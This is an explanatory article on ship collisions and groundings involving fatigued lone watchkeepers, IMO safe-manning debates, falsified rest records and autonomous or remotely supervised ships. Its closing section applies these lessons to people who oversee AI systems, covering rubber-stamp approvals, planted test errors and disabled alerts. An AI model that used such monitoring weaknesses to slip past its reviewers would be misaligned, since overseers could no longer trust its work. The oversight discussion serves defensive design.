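Fatigue probably contributed. The ferry's two second officers had recently changed to watches of eight hours on and eight off, which can mean 16 hours of work in a single day. Investigators used a computer model to estimate that an average person on this schedule would have been 5.3 times as likely as a rested one to have a lapse of attention at the time of the collision. The figure for the company's usual pattern was 4.9, so the change of schedule made little difference at that hour. Jersey Evening Post (2026) reported the 5.3 figure as though it described the actual crew, but the investigators had no record of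 how much anyone had slept. They also modelled only the second officers' hours, so we do not know how tired the lookout was.

L'Ecume II also had more than one person aboard who could keep watch. Its skipper, the only fully qualified watchkeeper, was almost certainly in the generator room, probably investigating an electrical fault that affected the boat's watch alarm. The owner had fitted the alarm after a deckhand fell asleep and grounded the boat in 2020. At least one deckhand was on the bridge, and the Bahamas Maritime Authority concluded from the turn to port that whoever was there could not fully judge the situation. The deckhands' certificate training covered only keeping a lookout by sight and hearing.

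A Jersey court jailed the ferry's officer for 20 months for conduct endangering ships or people, the Jersey Evening Post reported. The jury could not agree whether he was guilty of manslaughter. It cleared the lookout of manslaughter but could not agree on a lesser charge, and the court discharged him.

### Watching from the shore

A vessel traffic service can act as a second observer without adding anyone to a ship's crew, and its staff don't lose sleep because of that ship's port calls. But it can intervene only by radio or telephone, so it depends on someone on the bridge answering.

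There seem to be no published figures on how many sleeping officers radio calls have woken. The known cases are discouraging. Emma Janneke's master and Kairit's chief officer both slept through the calls. Bruce Stone's mate woke while the shore station was calling, but too late to stop. However, successful calls rarely lead to an investigation. An earlier call did get Kairit to turn at the start of the separation scheme, but it would not have been reported if the chief officer had not fallen asleep afterwards.

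The observer ashore also has to be looking at the right moment. Jersey's station had a single watch officer overnight, who handled both vessel traffic and coastguard radio. Like a lone watchkeeper on a bridge, the watch officer had no colleague to cover a short break. At 0527, with L'Ecume II almost out of the station's area and Commodore Goodwill not yet in it, the watch officer went to the toilet, where the radio was audible but the screens were out of sight. The ships collided at 0535, about 90 seconds before the watch officer got back.

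Before dawn on 24 October 2023, the 190-metre bulk carrier Polesie and the cargo ship Verity, half its length, were on crossing courses in the German Bight. Verity had to give way. The shore station was watching and called, but its last instruction made the situation worse. Polesie's seamen were supposed to serve as lookouts but habitually did not, and after port calls officers often kept the watch alone while the seamen cleaned hatches.

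The station's display warned of any two ships due to pass within half a mile. Small vessels set off the alarm so often that staff muted the sound and relied on experience to decide when to step in. At 0450, when the ships were 1.3 miles apart and just over five minutes from colliding, an assistant contacted Verity and asked what its officer meant to do. MAIB considered this late, because English court decisions suggest that the ship giving way should act at least 12 minutes before the ships would collide.

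The radio channel caused further delay. Each ship could hear the station but not the other ship, so the assistant spent about a minute relaying Verity's plan to turn to starboard and pass behind Polesie. Polesie's chief officer gave a vague reply about going "a little to starboard", and the assistant did not question it.

Polesie's chief officer turned further to port instead. A supervisor saw this on the screen and urgently told the chief officer to turn to starboard. The chief officer agreed and put the rudder hard to starboard nine seconds later, but after another 70 seconds Polesie ran into Verity's side. Verity sank within minutes, and five of its seven crew died.

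According to MAIB's reconstruction, the ships would have missed each other by at least about 75 metres if Polesie had kept turning to port. The investigators concluded that the chief officer had felt compelled to obey the supervisor's instruction. They had to infer this because the chief officer never explained the change of mind and the station's staff did not give full interviews. In its own review, the German authority defended the instruction as an attempt to enforce the rule against turning to port for a ship on one's port side. MAIB argued that by then a different rule applied, one that lets an officer take whatever action will best avoid a collision.

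Even on the German view of the rules, the instruction came too late to be safe. A ship takes time to respond to its rudder, and the turn takes more time to show on a screen ashore. When the assistant first called, Polesie had already begun a turn that the assistant had probably not noticed. In its summary, MAIB called the station's final intervention late and inappropriate.

The station had staffing problems like those aboard ship. One assistant was missing that night, and every watch in the previous week had been short by at least one person. Staff had guidance not to intervene when they could no longer predict what the ships would do, but none on how close was too close. An early call, while both ships still have room and time, carries much less risk than a late order, but it requires someone to be watching closely long before anything looks urgent.

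### When a second person helps

These cases suggest that the number of people aboard matters less than what the second person is doing, and whether the officer will listen. A made-up example shows how quickly the benefit can shrink. Suppose that an officer misses 100 dangers over the course of a career:

| Lookout | Dangers that both people miss or nobody mentions |
|---|---|
| Always on the bridge, notices nine in ten, reports them all | 10 |
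| The same, but off the bridge a fifth of the time | 28 |
| Also keeps quiet about half of what he notices | 64 |

Actual absences may do more harm than this, because officers do not send lookouts away at random. On Jambo and Kairit, the lookout was away during the hours when people are sleepiest, and on Commodore Goodwill he had to leave before every arrival, when the officer was busiest. A lookout is most useful if he stays on the bridge throughout the dark hours and other people do the rounds and the port preparations. If he has to leave, the officer should at least be standing up, with the watch alarm on and the next turn some way off.

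The lookout also has to know what to report and feel free to interrupt. An instruction such as "Tell me about anything that will pass within a mile, even if I'm on the telephone" would have given the lookout on Commodore Goodwill a clear reason to speak. If an officer treats such reports as a nuisance, the lookout will make fewer of them. The lookout should be able to call the master without the officer's permission, because an officer who is asleep, drunk or very tired cannot be relied on to give it.

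More people on the bridge do not help if they all make the same mistake. In a collision described by the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore, a ship's master, officer of the watch and helmsman followed the wrong vessel and lost track of another. None of them was a dedicated lookout, and the officer left the bridge for part of the time to escort the pilot off the ship. A dedicated lookout is more likely to notice a ship that the others have lost track of.

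Staggered hours can keep two watchkeepers from being least alert at the same time. On Kairit the chief officer worked from midnight to seven, but the seamen changed over at four. The chief officer had been on watch for more than five and a half hours when he sent the seaman below. The seaman was fresher, having been on watch for less than two hours.

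## Why do ships still sail with only two watchkeepers?

Since 2004 MAIB has wanted merchant ships of more than 500 gross tonnage to carry a master and two other watchkeeping officers. Governments have debated the idea at IMO several times without adopting it, and in 2026 a flag state can still certify a ship with a master and one mate. Opponents have argued that ships differ too much for a fixed number of officers, and that proper enforcement of the rest rules would show which ships need more people. But enforcement depends on rest records, which crews often falsify.

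### How a flag state arrives at a number

Under IMO's principles of minimum safe manning, resolution A.1047(27), a crew must be able to keep safe watches, moor the ship, fight fires, evacuate everyone on board and maintain the equipment, all within the limits on working hours. Governments adopted the resolution in November 2011 to replace one from 1999. There is no mathematical formula for turning these tasks into a number of people, according to the Nautical Institute's *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning*, so the number is a matter of judgement.

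In 2007 a group of governments and shipping bodies compared how countries decided how many crew a ship needed. According to the United States' *Report of the Correspondence Group* (2007), most governments started with the watches and then added the other work. Some tested the owner's proposal with scenarios, such as who would fight an engine-room fire at sea while others kept the watch. The only definitive way to measure the other work was to observe a ship's crew and count the hours, but this took so long that most governments used standard estimates for each type of ship. Several members of the group worried that these calculations left out much of the work beyond watchkeeping. If so, the estimates were probably least accurate for ships that call at ports often, because their officers have the most such work.

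Under the 1999 principles, all ships except those "of limited size" were supposed to have enough deck officers for three watches, so that the master would not have to keep regular watches. The UK included this in its own guidance, but its crewing table made an exception for near-coastal ships of 500 to 3,000 tons if the master kept watch.

Scot Venture, a 90-metre ship in the same fleet as Scot Carrier, sailed under this rule. It hit a buoy in a narrow Danish channel in January 2004. Two weeks later, a new certificate required it to carry a third navigating officer, but only outside an area that stretched from Norway to the south-west corner of Portugal and included the Baltic. The investigators could not see why the area was exempt, according to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of contact with Number 16 buoy* (2004). Officers inside it faced dense traffic and frequent port calls, while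 passages outside it were usually longer and quieter, with fewer interruptions to sleep.

Ten years later, MAIB suggested that the rule might date from a time when coastal ships spent much longer in port. Two officers could then manage the watches and the port work without becoming too tired. Faster cargo handling has since shortened port stays, while inspections and paperwork have increased.

MAIB also compared Scot Venture's certificate with that of a similar ship in the same trade under another European flag. Scot Venture needed seven people, including two navigating officers, the master and chief officer. The other ship needed only five people, but three of them were navigating officers, a master, a chief officer and another officer of the watch. Its chief officer also had to be a qualified chief engineer. The total crew required by a certificate is a poor guide to how much sleep the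 watchkeepers will get.

### From recommendation 2004/206 to 2014/110

In 2004, MAIB recommended (2004/206) that the UK regulator, the MCA, seek an international minimum of a master and two bridge watchkeeping officers on merchant ships over 500 tons, with exemptions only for limited local operations. A purely British rule would not have covered foreign-flagged ships passing the British coast, such as Danio.

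In 2006 the UK, several other governments and the European Commission persuaded IMO to reopen the 1999 principles. The United Kingdom's *Review of the principles for establishing the safe manning levels of ships* (2006) proposed only new wording for a non-binding resolution. Under that wording, a master and two other deck officers on ships over 500 tons "should be considered normal in all circumstances", and governments should consider the circumstances "very carefully" before accepting fewer.

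Besides MAIB's study, the UK cited a Swedish study of 32 collisions and groundings between 1997 and 2002. Of these, 84% happened between 2300 and 0800, which is 37.5% of the day. The UK also responded to the suggestion that crews needed better training rather than more people, writing that training is of "little use if the seafarer is fast asleep on the bridge".

In 2007 a group compared national methods, and most of its members wanted IMO to set goals and let each government decide how many people a ship needed to meet them. Several members wanted one exception, a mandatory minimum of a master and two deck officers. A government that allowed fewer would have had to justify it and notify IMO. Several others thought the existing rules would be enough if governments enforced them vigorously.

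Goals have an advantage over fixed numbers because ships' workloads differ. A ship that makes one short crossing a day and ties up every night might be safe with two officers, while one that calls at three ports in 24 hours might not be safe with three. But goals do little good unless somebody can check whether the owner and the flag state have met them, and the next dispute was about such checks.

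In 2008 the UK proposed a mandatory procedure for deciding a ship's crew. Two years later, France and the UK, supported by Ireland, Denmark and Belgium, asked for a procedure that outsiders could audit and verify. An IMO working group then removed the wording that would have made the procedure mandatory, including the word "auditable". This account comes from *Comments on the report of the fifty-sixth session of the Sub-Committee* (2010), by ITF, the international federation of transport unions, and IFSMA, which represents shipmasters. Both organisations opposed the change. They reported that France and the UK called it regrettable, and that Malta objected to dropping the subject from the agenda because the work was unfinished.

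The 2011 resolution kept the advice to consider the circumstances very carefully before approving fewer than three officers, but left out the sentence that would have made three the norm. In May 2012 governments amended SOLAS to require each flag state to set a minimum crew for every ship, according to the Hong Kong Marine Department. Flag states must take IMO's guidance into account when they do this, but they can still approve two watchkeepers.

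Less than a year later, two more such ships ran aground with the watchkeeper asleep and no lookout posted. Beaumont grounded on the north coast of Spain in February 2013 and Danio in March, according to MAIB's *Annual Report*. MAIB then made a narrower recommendation (2014/110), asking the MCA to work with other European governments on a proposal that all ships in the short-sea trade carry at least two watchkeepers in addition to the master.

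The agency only partly accepted this. MAIB's *Annual Report 2014* attributes the first attempt's failure to "considerable opposition from international partners" and credits the agency for being willing to try again despite its doubts. A search found no record of the second attempt's outcome.

### Who would stand the watches?

In September 2014 InterManager, an association of companies that run ships on behalf of owners, made a different proposal together with ITF and the Nautical Institute. In InterManager, ITF and the Nautical Institute's *Seafarer fatigue, minimum manning and the mitigation of fatigue* (2014), they proposed that flag states should no longer count the master as a watchkeeper when setting the minimum crew. This sounds much like MAIB's recommendation, but the two could lead to quite different hours:

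| Officers aboard | Who keeps watch | Watch hours each, per week |
|---|---|---|
| Master and one mate | Both | 84 |
| Master and two mates | All three | 56 |
| Master and two mates | Only the mates | 84 |
| Master and three mates | Only the mates | 56 |

A ship with two mates would satisfy the 2014 proposal, but the mates would still work six hours on and six off. The master could take over some of their port work, which would help, since losing a rest period made officers much sleepier in the Project Horizon trials. Under MAIB's recommendation, the three officers could share the watches and each keep watch for 56 hours a week, but the master would still have to keep fixed watches.

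The Scot Venture accident is a reason to free the master from watchkeeping duties. MAIB did not think fatigue had contributed, because the chief officer had slept before his watch and did not feel tired. He was alone on the bridge in snow, less than a mile from the entrance to a channel he did not know. The master knew the channel well but was off watch until 0800, and the ship hit the buoy at 0755. The master had known the chief officer for only 16 days and had seen little of how he handled the ship, because they worked opposite watches.

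MAIB thought the burden of the master's own watches had probably contributed to the accident. A master who gets up for every narrow channel soon runs short of sleep, so he has to trust the mate with some of them. According to InterManager, ITF and the Nautical Institute, a mate who is unsure will hesitate to call the master, and often decide not to, because he knows how little sleep the master gets.

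Only the last arrangement in the table both frees the master from standing watch and gives the mates eight hours between watches. The UK's guidance called for that many officers only on ships of 3,000 tons or more on unlimited voyages.

### Too much work for two people

The strongest argument for a third officer is that two can hardly do all the work legally. On a six-on, six-off schedule, the rest rules leave each officer an average of one hour a day for work other than watches. InterManager and its partners concluded that officers must be doing some of that work on watch, when they should be keeping a lookout, or during their required rest.

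They also compared seafarers with other transport workers. "In no other profession, let alone a safety critical one", they wrote, may people work up to 91 hours a week for months on end. Lorry drivers in the EU may drive at most 56 hours in one week and 90 in two, an average of 45 a week. An officer on six-on, six-off spends nearly twice that average on watch.

Over a whole year the difference can disappear. An officer who spends half the year on leave stands about 2,200 hours of watches, roughly what a lorry driver would drive in 48 weeks at the limit. An officer who works two months aboard and takes one at home stands about 2,900. (InterManager and its partners gave more than 3,200 for this pattern, but 84 hours a week does not add up to that much.) The weekly comparison is more important for safety, though, because long leave does not help an officer who is short of sleep in the sixth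 week aboard.

Evidence from serving officers supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In a 2007 Swedish study cited by InterManager and its partners, officers on ships with two watches more often slept less than six hours a day and more often nodded off than those on ships with three. The researchers described these results only as tendencies. Among members of the Nautical Institute who answered its questionnaires, the share worried about crew size rose from 60% in 2005 to 85% in 2010. These figures measure officers' concern, but not how much safer a third officer would make a ship.

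In *Fatigue with respect to Ships Manning Levels* (2006), ICFTU, an international confederation of trade unions, told IMO that fatigue had become "endemic" and that governments had not put the 1999 principles into effect. MAIB came to a similar view in its 2023 review of missing lookouts and disabled alarms. In all the accidents, the crew was at or near the legal minimum and too small for the ship's work, and daily maintenance took priority over posting a lookout.

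### The owners' case

Shipowners did not deny that fatigue was a problem, but their main objection was that it has many causes and that governments were not enforcing existing limits. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS) and the International Shipping Federation (ISF) made this argument to IMO in their *Review of the principles for establishing the safe manning levels of ships* (2006). Together with BIMCO, another association, they represented more than two thirds of the world's merchant tonnage.

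They argued that if a ship is "insufficiently manned, this should be apparent" from its failure to keep to the rest rules. They asked whether port inspectors checked only that rest records existed, not whether the recorded hours were legal. They also asked whether too much paperwork was part of the problem, and whether better bridge equipment could reduce fatigue. One member of the 2007 group similarly argued for concentrating on "the prevention of fatigue rather than on specifying the number" of watchkeepers.

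Reducing the work could in principle help as much as adding an officer. In 2013 the Danish Maritime Authority proposed fewer procedures and more digital reporting, and the EU was testing ways to simplify customs formalities for short-sea ships. MAIB praised such efforts but maintained that sailing with two watchkeepers was no longer safe, and would not be until the workload had actually fallen. Less paperwork would also not reduce the cargo work that kept Danio's chief officer up until 2300.

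ICS and ISF acknowledged a suspicion that a few flag states were "competing" over how small a crew they would approve. Competition between owners also makes it costly for one to add an officer when others don't. In 2004 Intrada, which managed Scot Venture, believed its six ships generally carried one more person than many of its competitors' ships, yet none had a third navigating officer. Short-sea ships also compete with lorries for some cargoes, so higher crew costs could push freight onto the roads, though it is unclear whether one officer's wages would be enough to do so.

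A search found no published estimate, from either side, of what a third officer would cost. The UK told IMO in 2006 only that prevention might often cost very little compared with accidents. One more officer would have increased Danio's crew from six to seven. The owner would also have to cover leave. If officers work eight weeks aboard and then spend four at home, as Scot Venture's master usually did, each post takes one and a half people. On that pattern, Danio's owner would have needed 12 more officers to add one to each of its eight ships.

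Extra officers might not have been easy to find, since Intrada said it was increasingly hard to recruit and keep reliable chief officers. However, the third officer can hold a more junior certificate than the chief officer. Future chief officers also gain experience in these junior posts, so requiring more such posts could eventually ease the shortage.

An owner might still refuse to hire a third officer, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the officer costs €100,000 a year per ship and a grounding costs €5 million. The officer is then worth the cost only if he or she prevents at least one grounding every 50 years, or about one every six years across a fleet of eight ships. An owner who has never lost a ship this way may doubt the saving, and insurance would cover part of the loss.

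The risk also extends to other ships and the coast. MAIB's *Report on the investigation* of a near miss off the Humber describes how the 794-ton cargo ship Hoo Finch nearly collided with an 89,004-ton bulk carrier. Hoo Finch carried two watchkeepers, as its certificate required, and the mate was alone on the bridge after midnight. An owner who weighs only the cost of his own ship and insurance leaves out the risk to others.

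Another objection is that ships with three officers also have accidents, as BBC Marmara and Scot Carrier did. Scot Carrier had its accident even though its operator had added an extra officer where practical after the earlier accidents in its fleet. However, both officers on watch had been drinking, and one of them was on a video chat. A third officer gives the others more time to sleep, but should not be expected to prevent drinking or video chats.

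NCL Salten is stronger evidence for the objection. It had a master, a chief officer and a second officer, and the second officer said he had fallen asleep. In Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care*, Helen Sampson, who directs the university's research centre on seafarers, pointed out that the ship had called at three ports in the previous 24 hours. That many port calls may deprive even three officers of much of the rest that a larger crew is supposed to give them.

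A third watchkeeping officer would not provide a lookout. InterManager and its partners noted that in a crew of five or six, the seamen have to handle cargo and maintain the ship by day, so they do not stand lookout at night. Adding an officer would not change the number of seamen, so the officer of the watch would be better rested but could still be alone.

### Clearing the red cells

Rest records would reveal an undermanned ship, as the owners argue, only if the records were true. On Danio the crew entered their hours in a spreadsheet after working them, and a cell turned red if the entries broke the limits on work and rest. The crew then changed the hours until the red disappeared, copied the result into another report, signed it, sent it to the office and filed a copy aboard.

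The chief officer did five hours of cargo work on 14 March 2013, two days before the grounding, but the record showed only two. This cut his recorded working day from 17 hours to 14, the maximum that leaves the required ten hours of rest. Two other days that month also total exactly 14 hours on the spreadsheet reproduced in MAIB's report. Those entries may be genuine, but an inspector might reasonably have asked about them.

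Comparing the false entries with other evidence would have exposed them. The terminal's loading times would have contradicted the chief officer's record. The notice on the bridge named two lookouts, but the rest records showed no lookout duty for either of them. MAIB thought that a cursory look at these records would have revealed that nobody was keeping a lookout.

Several auditors and inspectors had the chance to find problems on the ship. Auditors from Germanischer Lloyd, the classification society that certified the ship's safety management system, recorded no faults in December 2010 or May 2011. In February 2013 the owner's own auditor wrote that the master and crew had "a sufficient understanding and knowledge" of the system, but the master did not know that it contained instructions for what to do after a grounding. Port inspectors did find false records in 2009, but MAIB found that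 the owner then did very little about the long hours behind them.

MAIB concluded that the crew had felt compelled to run the ship with "only a pretence of compliance". It recommended that the owner's auditors compare what crews actually do with the written procedures.

From September to November 2014, port inspectors ran a campaign to check that crews kept accurate rest records and that ships posted lookouts and recorded them. They worked under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, through which European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections, and the MCA led the task force. MAIB hoped the campaign would show how hard it was for small crews to obey the limits. A search did not find the results.

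### A culture of adjustment

Six years after the campaign, the World Maritime University's *A culture of adjustment* (2020) found that false records were still common. IMO itself had founded the university. The researchers used interviews, focus groups and case studies, according to Fields in *Adjustment of seafarers’ records is a widespread problem*. More than 85% of the participants who were not seafarers knew of malpractice in the records, as Nautilus Federation's *Systemic failures in work and rest hours regulations putting lives at risk* (2020) reports. The researchers blamed crews that were too small for the work.

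Researchers also found that inspectors rarely checked whether the records were accurate, according to Lloyd's List's *‘Systemic failures’ of safe manning rules*. One seafarer told the researchers that "everything is geared towards upholding this lie".

The 85% figure is the share of people ashore in the study who knew that falsification happened, not the share of records that are false. People with experience of the problem may have been more willing to take part. Interviews and focus groups are good for learning how and why crews falsify records, but they cannot show how many ships do it. Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2024) returned to the subject in *Quantifying an inconvenient truth*.

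Interviews with 20 seafarers for *Ship first*, a 2021 article in *Marine Policy*, give the clearest account of why seafarers adjust their records. Almost all of them had done so. They said crews were too small for the workload and so repeatedly broke the limits, especially during port work and on six-on, six-off watches. They adjusted the records mainly because they feared what would happen if an inspector found a violation, and some worried about their jobs.

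This makes the stricter enforcement that owners call for harder to carry out than it sounds. An officer who reports his hours honestly risks trouble for himself and the ship, but cannot hire the extra person who would prevent the violation. If inspectors punish recorded violations more severely but crews stay the same size, crews have more reason to falsify their records. Enforcement is more likely to work if inspectors compare the records with other evidence and the penalty falls on the company.

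Shipowners rejected the university's findings. Their representative, Dirk Max Johns, objected that the researchers had accused seafarers, owners, flag states and inspectors of "systematic evasion", according to Kelly's *Fatigue another inconvenient truth*, published by a federation of seafarers' unions. But in 2006 the owners' own bodies, ICS and ISF, had asked whether inspectors needed better "backing evidence" that rest records were correct, which suggests that they knew the records could be wrong.

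They had also asked whether the new Maritime Labour Convention would help, because it obliged flag states to inspect and certify working conditions, including hours and crew size. The convention had been in force for seven years when the university published its report in 2020.

### Could stricter rest rules do it instead?

IMO's current rewrite of STCW need not change the number of officers, because flag states set that under SOLAS. The separate discussion of working hours, which continues until 2027, could have more effect. Governments could make two-watchkeeper ships impractical without ever agreeing on a third officer, simply by changing the weekly limit:

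| Weekly limit | Hours left after 84 hours of watches | Hours left after 56 hours of watches |
|---|---|---|
| At least 77 hours' rest (now) | 7 | 35 |
| At least 84 hours' rest | 0 | 28 |
| At most 72 hours' work | None: the watches alone exceed the limit by 12 | 16 |

The Maritime Labour Convention already lets countries limit work to 72 hours a week instead of setting minimum hours of rest. If IMO and the convention's members made the 72-hour limit the only option, two officers could no longer cover a full week at sea. Ships that spend several nights a week in port might still manage with two, as long as the port work was light. This would answer much of the objection that a fixed number of watchkeepers ignores the differences between ships.

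Sampson also wants governments to overhaul the rest rules, because seafarers can be short of rest even when a ship obeys them. But a lower limit on working hours would put more entries in breach on a ship like Danio, and a crew that already changes its entries could change those too. Inspectors would need some independent check on the hours. Transponder records show when a ship berthed and sailed, and terminal staff know when cargo work started and stopped. An inspector could have used those times to find the three hours missing from the chief officer's record in a few minutes.

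## What do these accidents show about one person overseeing automation?

Some technology companies want to let the officer of the watch leave the bridge when there is nothing to do there. *B0* (Lehtovaara and Tervo, 2018), written for the engineering company ABB, sets out the idea. It labels the watches that STCW allows by the number of people on the bridge: B2 for an officer and a lookout at night, B1 for an officer alone by day. B0 would be an empty bridge, with alarms to call the officer back. Many ships already run their engine rooms this way, with no engineer on watch.

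ABB's paper starts from the same problem seen in the groundings. An officer crossing an ocean in clear weather may go a whole watch without touching any equipment, become tired and then react late. The paper argues that an officer who has been resting or doing other work should be more alert when an alarm sounds, and that most of the crew could work something close to office hours. It gives no experiment to support this. Officers could plausibly sleep better, but someone woken by an alarm in the small hours is slow at first and has to adjust to the dark.

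The paper therefore allows a full hour for the officer to take over: up to 15 minutes to reach the bridge and up to 45 to adjust to the dark and assess the situation. The paper proposes these limits, and uses that hour to calculate the two-hour limit and the longest unattended time:

| Condition | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nearest ship, land or shallow water in any direction | More than 10 miles away |
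| Land, shallow water or traffic within 45 degrees of the heading | None within 96 miles |
| Closest approach of any other ship | More than 1 mile off and more than 2 hours ahead |
| Longest time with nobody on the bridge | 5 h 24 min at 15 knots, 8 h 36 min at 10 knots |

The weather must also be good, and the ship must be outside any vessel traffic service area. Lehtovaara and Tervo calculated the longest unattended time by dividing 96 miles, which they took as the radar's maximum range, by the ship's speed and then subtracting the hour.

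The weak point is the 96-mile range, because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth hides other ships long before that distance. An antenna 40 metres above the sea can detect a ship 25 metres high at about 25 miles. Two ships heading for each other at 15 knots each would meet 50 minutes later, so the officer would not get the full hour. Satellite reports of other ships' transponder signals could give earlier warning, but not of vessels without a transponder.

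The limits also exclude the waters where Danio, Jambo, BBC Marmara and Scot Carrier had their accidents. Ships in the short-sea trade seldom have 96 clear miles ahead of them, so an unattended bridge would do little to help their officers, who are among the most tired.

In June 2026 four companies agreed to study a conditional unmanned bridge for a very large ore carrier, a type of ship that spends much of its time in open ocean. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes the project as a concept study, so there are no results from sea yet. The shipowner, Polaris, will use its own operating data and its crew's response times to decide when the bridge needs a person, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. Avikus, the Korean company that makes the navigation system, expects conditional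 unmanned bridges to be the first kind of autonomous shipping on the market.

### Cameras as lookouts

To replace the lookout on an empty bridge, Lehtovaara and Tervo wanted cameras that see as far and as widely as a person, infrared equipment for the night, and software to identify what the cameras pick up. They added microphones because Rule 5 also requires a lookout by hearing. At least two independent systems would have to confirm that the sea was clear.

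Some ships already use automated lookouts to assist the crew. One made by Orca AI was filming from Ionic Aspis, a tanker anchored near Stena Immaculate, when Solong hit Stena Immaculate. MarineLink's *Marine Accident Investigation News* (2026) reports that its daylight cameras showed dense fog. Fog around one tanker does not establish what Solong's master could see, but the footage shows that fog can block a daylight camera's view as well as a person's.

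A camera on Solong might not have helped much, because the ship's instruments had already detected the tanker, as Scot Carrier's had detected the barge. Nobody acted on either detection, and Solong's officer could have missed a camera's warning too. An automated lookout would add more if it could wake the master or steer the ship clear by itself. Robosys Automation, for example, offers software meant to navigate and avoid collisions without a person.

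### One operator ashore, several ships

Other companies plan to move the watchkeeper ashore. Kongsberg, a Norwegian company, has an onshore bridge whose crew can monitor several vessels at once, as Krogness describes in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. The vessels navigate themselves and notify the crew when they need support. Man and Persson, who studied onshore centres for ferries, describe this as a shift from controlling a ship directly to supervising it.

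Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that one operator will oversee several ships on long ocean passages. With mature automation, operators would seldom need to intervene and would gradually lose their skills and "ship sense". Porathe draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the better industrial automation works, the less practice its operators get, even though they must still handle the situations it cannot.

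Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested several parts of this in a simulator. The 32 participants, who were navigators or video gamers, watched one ship or three for 5 or 30 minutes before something went wrong, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with it. Some had software that helped them decide what to do. Each participant faced two emergencies. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take over.

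Participants did worse when they had three ships rather than one, when they had less time, and when they didn't have the decision software. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Monitoring time affected participants' boredom but had only a minor effect on their performance.

That last result is only partly reassuring. Thirty minutes is a twelfth of a six-hour watch, and Project Horizon found that officers became sleepier as a watch went on. Participants had also just dealt with one emergency before they had to spot another, whereas a real operator might not have seen one for months. Boredom could matter much more in practice. The experiment also doesn't establish how many ships one person can safely oversee. Participants did worse with three ships than with one, but that doesn't show that either number is acceptable.

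Another simulator experiment tested judgement more than alertness. Seven deck officers each handled the same eight traffic situations in a Norwegian fjord, aboard an 80-metre container ship that steered itself. When the system found a possible conflict, it alerted the officer and showed its avoidance plan on a chart. The officer then had one to two minutes to decide whether to take over. Some of the plans were unsafe, and three independent experts judged when an officer needed to step in.

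The officers did well in simple traffic but made more mistakes in complex situations, and they differed greatly from one another. One took over in seven of the eight situations and another in only two. In one situation, five of the seven officers took over although the experts thought it unnecessary. Officers who said they understood the system's reasoning were not clearly more accurate than the others. If this holds more widely, asking operators whether they understand the automation is a poor way to judge whether they can supervise it.

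These officers had only just arrived on the bridge and knew that something needed their attention, so boredom and sleep can't explain their mistakes. A minute or two may be too short to understand what is happening in a crowded fjord. An operator who switches between several ships would often be in the same position.

*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* proposes a display that would appear automatically with an alarm and quickly bring the operator up to date. The benefit of decision software in Veitch and colleagues' experiment gives this proposal some support. But *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, a trial in which six people monitored simulated cargo ships, suggests that human problems can remain even if all the equipment is reliable. The body clock also still affects operators who work ashore. In four-hour trials of remote control by day and by night,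 some measures showed more fatigue at night.

### What the autonomous ships code requires

IMO adopted a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

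The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), covers single functions as well as whole ships, so it can apply to a ship that has a crew aboard but navigates by itself. Its main provisions on human supervision are these:

- One human master is responsible for the ship at any given time. The master may be in a centre ashore, but has to be aboard if anybody else is.
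- The people in charge must be able to understand what the system is doing, supervise it and override it. The override should be simple, independent of the system and immediate.
- They should always be "able and prepared to take over" from the automation, with "ample time and sufficient information" to do so.
- Watchkeeping duties should be "designed to maintain operational attentiveness".
- A ship that leaves the conditions in which its flag state has approved it to operate should enter a fallback state, a planned condition meant to keep it from doing harm.

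An unattended bridge is hard to reconcile with the third provision, because an officer asleep in a cabin is not ready to take over at once. The officer is perhaps ready enough if nothing can happen for an hour, but each flag state would have to decide whether that satisfies the code.

The code doesn't seem to limit how many ships one operator may supervise, specify how long "ample time" is, or give a test of attentiveness. A centre that operates several ships needs a separate safe manning document for each, and a watchkeeping plan that every flag state concerned has approved. If the owner adds a second ship to a centre approved for one, the flag state may need to review its approval.

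Leaving out numbers is reasonable because the technology is changing and nobody has shown whether an operator can safely handle two ships or ten. But the code bases crew size on the same IMO principles under which flag states still approve ships with a master and one mate. If flag states interpret those principles as loosely for shore centres, an operator could be given more ships than the experiments suggest one person can handle safely.

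### What carries over from the bridge

Porathe applies lessons from other automation to ships. We apply lessons from ships to people who check the work of AI systems, such as programs that write software or handle customers' money. This is our inference, not a finding of the accident investigators. But they have spent decades studying what happens when one person watches a machine that is nearly always right, and some of the failures don't seem to depend on being at sea.

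A check that somebody is present doesn't show that they are paying attention. Motion sensors on Japanese ships registered a sleeper's movements as normal activity. Similarly, a reviewer can click "approve" on an AI system's proposal without paying attention to it. Giving the reviewer an occasional problem with a known answer would be a better check. Airports do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of harmless luggage. Ships' officers would need to take such tests in a simulator, because a false echo on a real ship's radar could cause a dangerous turn. A planted error in an AI system's work would be less risky, as long as somebody removed it before it had any effect.

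People also disable safeguards that interrupt them too often. Ships' officers disabled watch alarms, and staff at the German shore station disabled their collision alarm. Giving an operator more ships would relieve the boredom but add to the interruptions. If each ship produced 20 alerts in a six-hour watch, far fewer than many ships produce today, an operator with six ships would get one every three minutes, as often as a watch alarm on its shortest setting. Under the autonomous ships code, designers should keep alerts to a minimum and, where practicable, give no more than one for each situation. Whether operators leave the alerts on will depend on how well designers do this.

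Records can list safeguards that weren't in place, such as the lookouts in Scot Carrier's logbook. Automatic records are harder to falsify, and the code requires ships to store data for at least 30 days in enough detail to reconstruct the automation's decisions. But a record that an operator acknowledged an alert doesn't show that they understood it.

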